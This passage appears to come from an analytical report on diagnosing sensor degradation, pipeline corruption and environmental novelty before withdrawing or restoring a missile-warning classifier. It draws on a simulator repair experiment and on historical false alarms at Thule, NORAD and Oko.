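| Input-only novelty detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reference source, read before the pipeline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reference source, read after the pipeline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
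| Second sensor with its own pipeline | If it affects the sensors differently | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test pattern injected after the sensor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checksums, timestamps and records of origin | No | No | Yes | No |
| Doubled exposure | No | Offsets, but not loss of gain | Offsets, but not wrong scaling | No |
| Known-answer test | No | No | No | Yes |

The known-answer test bypasses the sensor and the pipeline, so it can't detect faults in either. The table has no column for latent defects because none of these tests reliably finds them.

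In the ideal case, sensor degradation, pipeline corruption and an altered model each have a test that responds only to that fault, but environmental novelty has no such test. In Jung's terms, sensor degradation is isolable from novelty, but not the reverse. Operators can therefore diagnose novelty only by exclusion, when the novelty detector raises a flag and all the other tests pass.

It is hard to see how a test could isolate novelty, because every observation of the scene depends on a sensor. The best substitute is agreement between very different sensors that something unusual is there. A weather report of high cloud would also support the conclusion that the scene has dimmed. But each of these sources has its own measurement chain, and a weather report would not help detect a new rocket.

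### How far exclusion can be trusted

A diagnosis by exclusion is only as strong as the tests' coverage, meaning the share of faults that they would detect. Suppose that faults in the sensor or pipeline cause three quarters of a detector's flags and novelty causes the rest. If the other tests have coverage $c$ and never raise false alarms, the probability of novelty when they all pass is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75(1-c)}.$$

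This is 40% if the tests detect half of all faults, 77% if they detect 90%, and 97% if they detect 99%. Adding tests helps only if they detect faults the others miss. Two tests that each detect 90% of faults would together detect 99% if their misses were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same faults.

Engineers can't easily measure coverage, because they usually test against faults they have already thought of. After the false warning of June 3, 1980, NORAD changed its software to recognize a repeat of the error. The new check did not immediately identify a similar error three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter.

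The prior odds of each cause also matter. Hart and Goldwater report 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate warning data from January 1979 to June 1980. Each followed either a real physical detection or a change in the sensors' configuration. NORAD spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. These figures suggest that odd data comes from the outside world far more often than from the pipeline. But most of the physical events were probably familiar, such as known types of launch and natural heat sources, so the figures don't show how likely odd data is to come from something new.

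Simultaneous faults are also hard to tell apart. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls a system strongly isolable if it can isolate any number of faults at once. A different signature for each fault isn't enough for this. In the table, novelty combined with sensor degradation gives almost the same pattern as sensor degradation alone, so a failed reference test shows that the sensor is faulty but doesn't rule out novelty.

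The sizes of the residuals can sometimes help show whether a sensor fault explains the whole change in a reading. Suppose the background reading falls from 10 to 4, and a reference source that should read 8 reads 6. A constant sensor offset of −2 would explain only 2 of the 6 units lost from the background. After correcting for it, the background still reads 6 instead of 10, so the operators need to find another cause. Operators who stopped at the first failed test would correct the sensor data but miss the change in the scene.

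## Whether the cause must be known before a classifier is withdrawn

Diagnosis takes time, so operators have to decide whether to let the classifier keep labeling tracks while they run their tests. One view is that they should withdraw it as soon as they doubt it and look for the cause afterwards. The opposing view is that they can't withdraw it safely until they know the cause, because the cause determines what can replace the classifier.

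### The case for suspending first

The Personnel Reliability Program suspends people before the certifying official knows the reason, and sometimes the official never learns it. For example, the Department of Defense lets victims of sexual assault report it in confidence. If the assault could affect a victim's work, medical staff may advise the official to suspend the victim without revealing the assault.

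Much of the reasoning also applies to classifiers. An unfit classifier does harm for as long as people rely on it, whatever made it unfit. If finding the cause takes days or months, it seems reckless to keep using the classifier in the meantime.

But this assumes a better replacement is available. When the program suspends a missile officer, another certified officer takes over, and the suspended officer's debts or drinking don't affect the replacement. A classifier's replacement may well receive the same bad data.

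Withdrawing a classifier on "any doubt" would also withdraw it too often. Even with nothing changed, a novelty detector at the conventional threshold would raise a flag about every 2.2 hours. If each flag took the classifier out of service for an hour, it would be unavailable more than a third of the time. A workable rule would require stronger evidence, such as a failed reference test or a shift across a whole batch of tracks.

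An enemy could exploit a strict suspend-first rule too. By dazzling a satellite or launching decoys, it could make the inputs look novel and lead the operators to switch off part of their own warning system. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the northern warning radars of the 1960s in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. An attacker could deceive the radars or black them out, but the operators could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack if they could distinguish it from an ordinary breakdown.

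### What can replace the classifier

The argument for diagnosing first is that each cause affects the possible replacements differently. If a film on the optics hides faint launches from the classifier, it also hides them from a person reading the same images. If the ground software is at fault, the sensor's raw signal may still be sound. And if the scene is novel, the track that raised the flag may be the one that most needs attention, so setting it aside as bad data would be a serious mistake.

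The table shows which fallbacks each cause leaves trustworthy. The entries are inferences from the definitions of the causes, not experimental results.

| Cause | Person reading the model's inputs | Person reading the sensor's raw signal | Approved classifier on a backup computer, same inputs | Different kind of sensor with its own pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | No | No | No | Yes |
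| Pipeline corruption | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environmental novelty | Often | Often | No | Often |
| Altered weights or faulty processor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latent defect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the cause doesn't affect the fallback, which may have other weaknesses. For instance, a person can't easily interpret uncorrected infrared data, so "raw signal" might in practice mean a signal processed by an older, trusted version of the ground software. The entries for novelty say "often" because a person might recognize an unfamiliar rocket as a rocket, but might also be fooled by it.

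A different kind of sensor is the only fallback in the table that no cause clearly rules out, so operators who have one can withdraw the classifier with little or no diagnosis. In missile warning, this would mean relying on radar, which gives less warning. For missiles flying over the North Pole, Wainstein and colleagues put the warning time at about 15 minutes with the northern radars and perhaps 27 minutes with infrared satellites. These figures describe early systems, but they suggest that giving up the satellites entirely could reduce the warning time by almost half.

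The immediate value of a diagnosis can be calculated if the operators can estimate the harm $L(a,k)$ from each option $a$ under each cause $k$. If cause $k$ has probability $p_k$, a perfect diagnosis would reduce the expected harm by

$$\min_a \sum_k p_k L(a,k)\;-\;\sum_k p_k \min_a L(a,k).$$

Suppose a failing sensor and a novel scene are equally likely, and the harm is the share of launches missed. Here are some made-up figures:

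| Option | Missed if the sensor is failing | Missed if the scene is novel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the classifier | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Person reading the images | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Radar | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

Radar is the best choice when the cause is unknown, with 7.5% missed. A diagnosis would let the operators use radar for a failing sensor and a person for a novel scene, and miss 5% in either case. Switching to radar at once lowers the miss rate by 22.5 percentage points, and the diagnosis lowers it by another 2.5. If there were no radar, the person would be the better choice under both causes, so a diagnosis would not change the decision at this stage.

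The argument for diagnosing first is much stronger if a fallback could be worse than the classifier. Suppose there is no radar, and a person reading images from the failing sensor misses 40% of launches. The person still misses fewer launches on average than the classifier, at 22.5%, but replacing the classifier now does harm if the sensor is at fault. Knowing the cause would reduce the average miss rate to 17.5%.

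### Right and wrong repairs on a simulated runway

Hindy and colleagues used their flight simulator to measure how much choosing the wrong repair reduced accuracy. After an alert, they applied a repair, continued for 100 more samples, and measured the mean squared error of the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. The error had been 0.17 before anything changed.

For a degraded camera, the right repair was to replace it. For a new airport, it was to retrain the network with extra weight on the most recent samples. Applying either repair to the other problem counted as the wrong repair. They also tried generic retraining, which gives all samples equal weight. The average errors over 100 trials were:

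| What changed | No repair | Generic retraining | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right repair was clearly best in both cases, but one wrong repair was much worse than the other. Replacing a sound camera at the new airport achieved almost nothing. Retraining the network on images from a bad camera removed about 64% of the added error and worked better than generic retraining.

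These figures also show how confident an operator would need to be before replacing the camera. If the camera is at fault with probability $p$, replacing it gives an expected error of $0.175p+0.759(1-p)$, and weighted retraining gives $0.428p+0.225(1-p)$. Replacement is better only if $p$ exceeds about 68%. (This ignores what the repairs cost and the option of doing both.)

The numbers should be interpreted cautiously. In the simulation, replacing the camera presumably meant going back to images without added noise, so this repair was almost bound to work. Retraining was also easier than it would be in missile warning, because a simulator can supply the correct position for every image, whereas there may be few or no confirmed launches of a new rocket. And a network retrained on images from a bad camera might do worse once the camera was replaced, which Hindy and colleagues didn't test.

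The experiment is also about repair, not the first minutes after an alert. Hindy and colleagues say that a sudden unsafe event should trigger a fallback immediately, during the same run, while repairs for a lasting shift can take longer.

In another experiment, they compared targeted repairs with a maintenance schedule that applied every repair at fixed intervals. Over 1,000 iterations, the schedule averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes, depending on the settings, and targeted repair had none. The schedule included the right repair every time, so its crashes came from delay rather than the lack of a diagnosis, since a shift could crash the aircraft within 45 iterations. When maintenance was twice as frequent as the shifts, the schedule had a lower average error than targeted repair (0.248 against 0.281) but still averaged 3.8 crashes.

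A better test of diagnosis would have compared it with applying every repair at the first alert. Hindy and colleagues reject that approach as costly and inefficient, which is probably true for real aircraft, but they didn't measure how it would perform. Their crash figures do support acting quickly.

### Four false alarms

Past false alarms in missile warning give some evidence of how long each stage takes. None involved a neural network, but each time people had to reject a machine's warning before they knew its cause.

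On October 5, 1960, days after the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, NORAD received an alarm at the highest level. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, attributes the alarm to the rising Moon. The radar projected two fans of beams, one above the other, and detected something passing through the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The system normally predicted where missiles would land. It made no such predictions this time, so NORAD treated the alarm as false.

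Wainstein and colleagues confirm the main points and add that a later investigation identified the Moon as the cause. Neither source gives the length of the investigation, but the order of events in Ray's history suggests that engineers had fixed the problem by July 1961.

The radar detected a real object, the Moon, so the change was in the scene. But the system also had a latent defect, because it couldn't exclude the Moon's echoes. According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement was for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but his summary doesn't mention the Moon.

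Two more kinds of false alarm followed, and none of the repairs for them would have stopped the Moon from setting off alarms. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas caused electrical interference, which appeared in only one fan at a time, and satellites set off alarms in both fans. Engineers put suppression kits on the vehicles, moved the test equipment into screened rooms, and modified the system so that satellites no longer triggered it.

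The alarm of November 9, 1979 came from the pipeline. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Carter. A test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Officials at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no such attack. A conference of the command posts judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

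Officials knew within two weeks that test data had reached the display, but not exactly how. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the failure of the machine involved, a message generator and recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

The faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarm was also in the pipeline, and the direct feeds again exposed the error within minutes. In the military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) adds that a smaller version of the error had occurred on May 28. The paper names the chip and has an attachment dated June 13, so investigators probably took about ten days from the main alarm to find it.

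Even then, they had located the fault but not fully explained it. Hart and Goldwater report that several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the reason for the failure. Their list of completed work gives no other reason. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes the chip as only "supposedly" the cause.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 is much less well documented. No official report of the investigation appears to be public, so the details rest on later recollections and press accounts. In the usual version, the Oko warning satellites registered a few missile launches from the United States, but ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. If that is right, an unusual scene again exposed a latent defect, this time in software that classified reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust.

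The last column of the table is inference, since none of these systems had a novelty detector.

| False alarm | Where the fault lay | Check that led people to reject it | Time to find the cause | Would a novelty detector have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | New scene and latent defect | No predicted impact points | Not recorded | Probably |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Pipeline | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Under two weeks for the test data; exact failure not reproduced after four months | Only if its training data contained no similar simulated attacks |
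| NORAD, June 1980 | Pipeline, after the analysis computer | Direct feeds showed no launches | About ten days | Not at the classifier's input; probably if it monitored outgoing messages |
| Oko, September 1983 (unofficial accounts) | New scene and latent defect | Ground radars detected nothing | Unknown | Doubtful |

The new radar at Thule had probably never recorded echoes from the Moon before, and something that takes 20 minutes to climb from one radar fan to the next doesn't move like a missile. In June 1980 the chip corrupted messages after the computer had analyzed the data, so a detector on a classifier's inputs would have received only uncorrupted data. The Oko case is doubtful because a reflection that resembles a rocket's exhaust closely enough to cause a false warning might also be too familiar for a detector to flag.

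A novelty flag would not have been a good reason to reject any of these alarms anyway. No country has ever launched a mass missile attack on the United States, so a detector trained on real data would also flag a genuine attack as novel. A second path from the sensors helped in the two NORAD cases, and it would have shown a real attack as well.

These cases probably make rejecting a bad output look easier than it is, because they are all false alarms. People start checking an alarm immediately, but a missed launch gives them nothing to check. A classifier that had begun to miss launches could therefore stay in service for a long time before anyone compared its labels with another sensor's data.

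### What operators need to know at once

In both NORAD cases, people rejected the warning within minutes because a comparison showed that the error arose somewhere after the sensors. They didn't need to know which machine or chip had failed. They could rely on the direct feeds because these bypassed the entire suspect part of the pipeline.

The same applies to choosing a classifier's fallback. Operators who can switch to an independent sensor of a different kind need to know almost nothing about where the fault is. If their only fallback is the sensor's raw signal, they need to know that the sensor is sound, and a reference source may be enough to show this. If the only fallback is a person reading the model's inputs, they need to check both the sensor and the pipeline.

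The Strategic Air Command adopted a rule of this kind after June 1980. Before then, its duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that under the new rule, in most conditions, the officer first compared NORAD's data with the direct feeds. This check was quick but located an error only roughly.

NORAD's search for the chip also shows the danger of diagnosing a fault on a live system. Budura records that NORAD turned off its output about 20 minutes after the first false indications on June 3, but switched to a backup computer only after trying to reproduce the error had caused the second alert.

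Hart and Goldwater were also concerned about whether the command posts could have handled a real attack while still looking for the source of false data. A fallback therefore has to be running before the search for the cause begins.

If a missile-warning classifier filters out tracks, a sensible first step, whatever the cause, is to stop it from discarding anything but leave its labels on the screen, marked as doubtful. The operators would then have to look at about nine events an hour, the number Space Force personnel were already tracking without the software. Novel tracks would reach a person, and if the sensor turned out to be at fault, the operators would have lost nothing by this. This step would not be enough during a mass attack, when hundreds of tracks might appear at once, or if the sensor had stopped detecting launches altogether.

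### Conditions for return to service

Returning a classifier to service requires a more exact diagnosis than withdrawing it, because someone has to choose a repair and show that it worked. The evidence needed depends on the cause.

If the sensor or pipeline was at fault and engineers have restored it to its approved condition, the results of the original approval tests apply again. The operators need to show that the restoration succeeded, for example with a reference source or a test pattern, but they don't have to remeasure the classifier's error rate. The same is true if the weights were damaged and engineers have reloaded and checked them.

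A new environment is harder to deal with, because the old tests contain little evidence about the new conditions. To be 95% confident that the miss rate for a new type of rocket is below 1%, the operators would need about 300 test launches without a miss, since $0.99^{299}\approx0.05$. At five real launches a month, collecting that many would take five years even if every launch were of the new type, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. A retrained classifier would also need its own approval.

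Intermittent faults need a period of observation as well as a repair. The June 1980 chip caused errors on May 28, June 3 and June 6, an average of one every 4.5 days. If errors continued at random at that rate after an ineffective repair, two weeks would still pass without one about 4% of the time. Two weeks without an error would therefore be fairly good evidence that the repair had worked, provided the equipment ran in the same configuration as before. According to Budura, the military planned to keep using the backup computer until it could verify the fixes to the main system.

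Sometimes nobody finds the exact cause. The investigation of November 1979 ended without identifying it, and Hartinger relied on safeguards meant to prevent a repetition whether the original error was human or mechanical. For example, moving software tests to a separate facility keeps test data away from the live display, however the data got there the first time. A fault needs to be located only as precisely as the safeguard requires. For a classifier, this could mean replacing a whole computer without finding out which chip was defective.

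A repair or safeguard covers only the faults it was designed for. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its earlier false warnings, but that false events continued. The comparison with an independent data path should therefore continue after the classifier returns to service.

The operators can also return a classifier to part of its work. If it is unreliable only over bright cloud, they can let it filter tracks under clear skies and send every track over cloud to a person. They need a dependable way to recognize bright cloud. A separate weather satellite would be better for this than a novelty detector if the detector also missed the tracks that the classifier got wrong. When the cloud clears, the classifier is fit to label all the tracks again without any repair.
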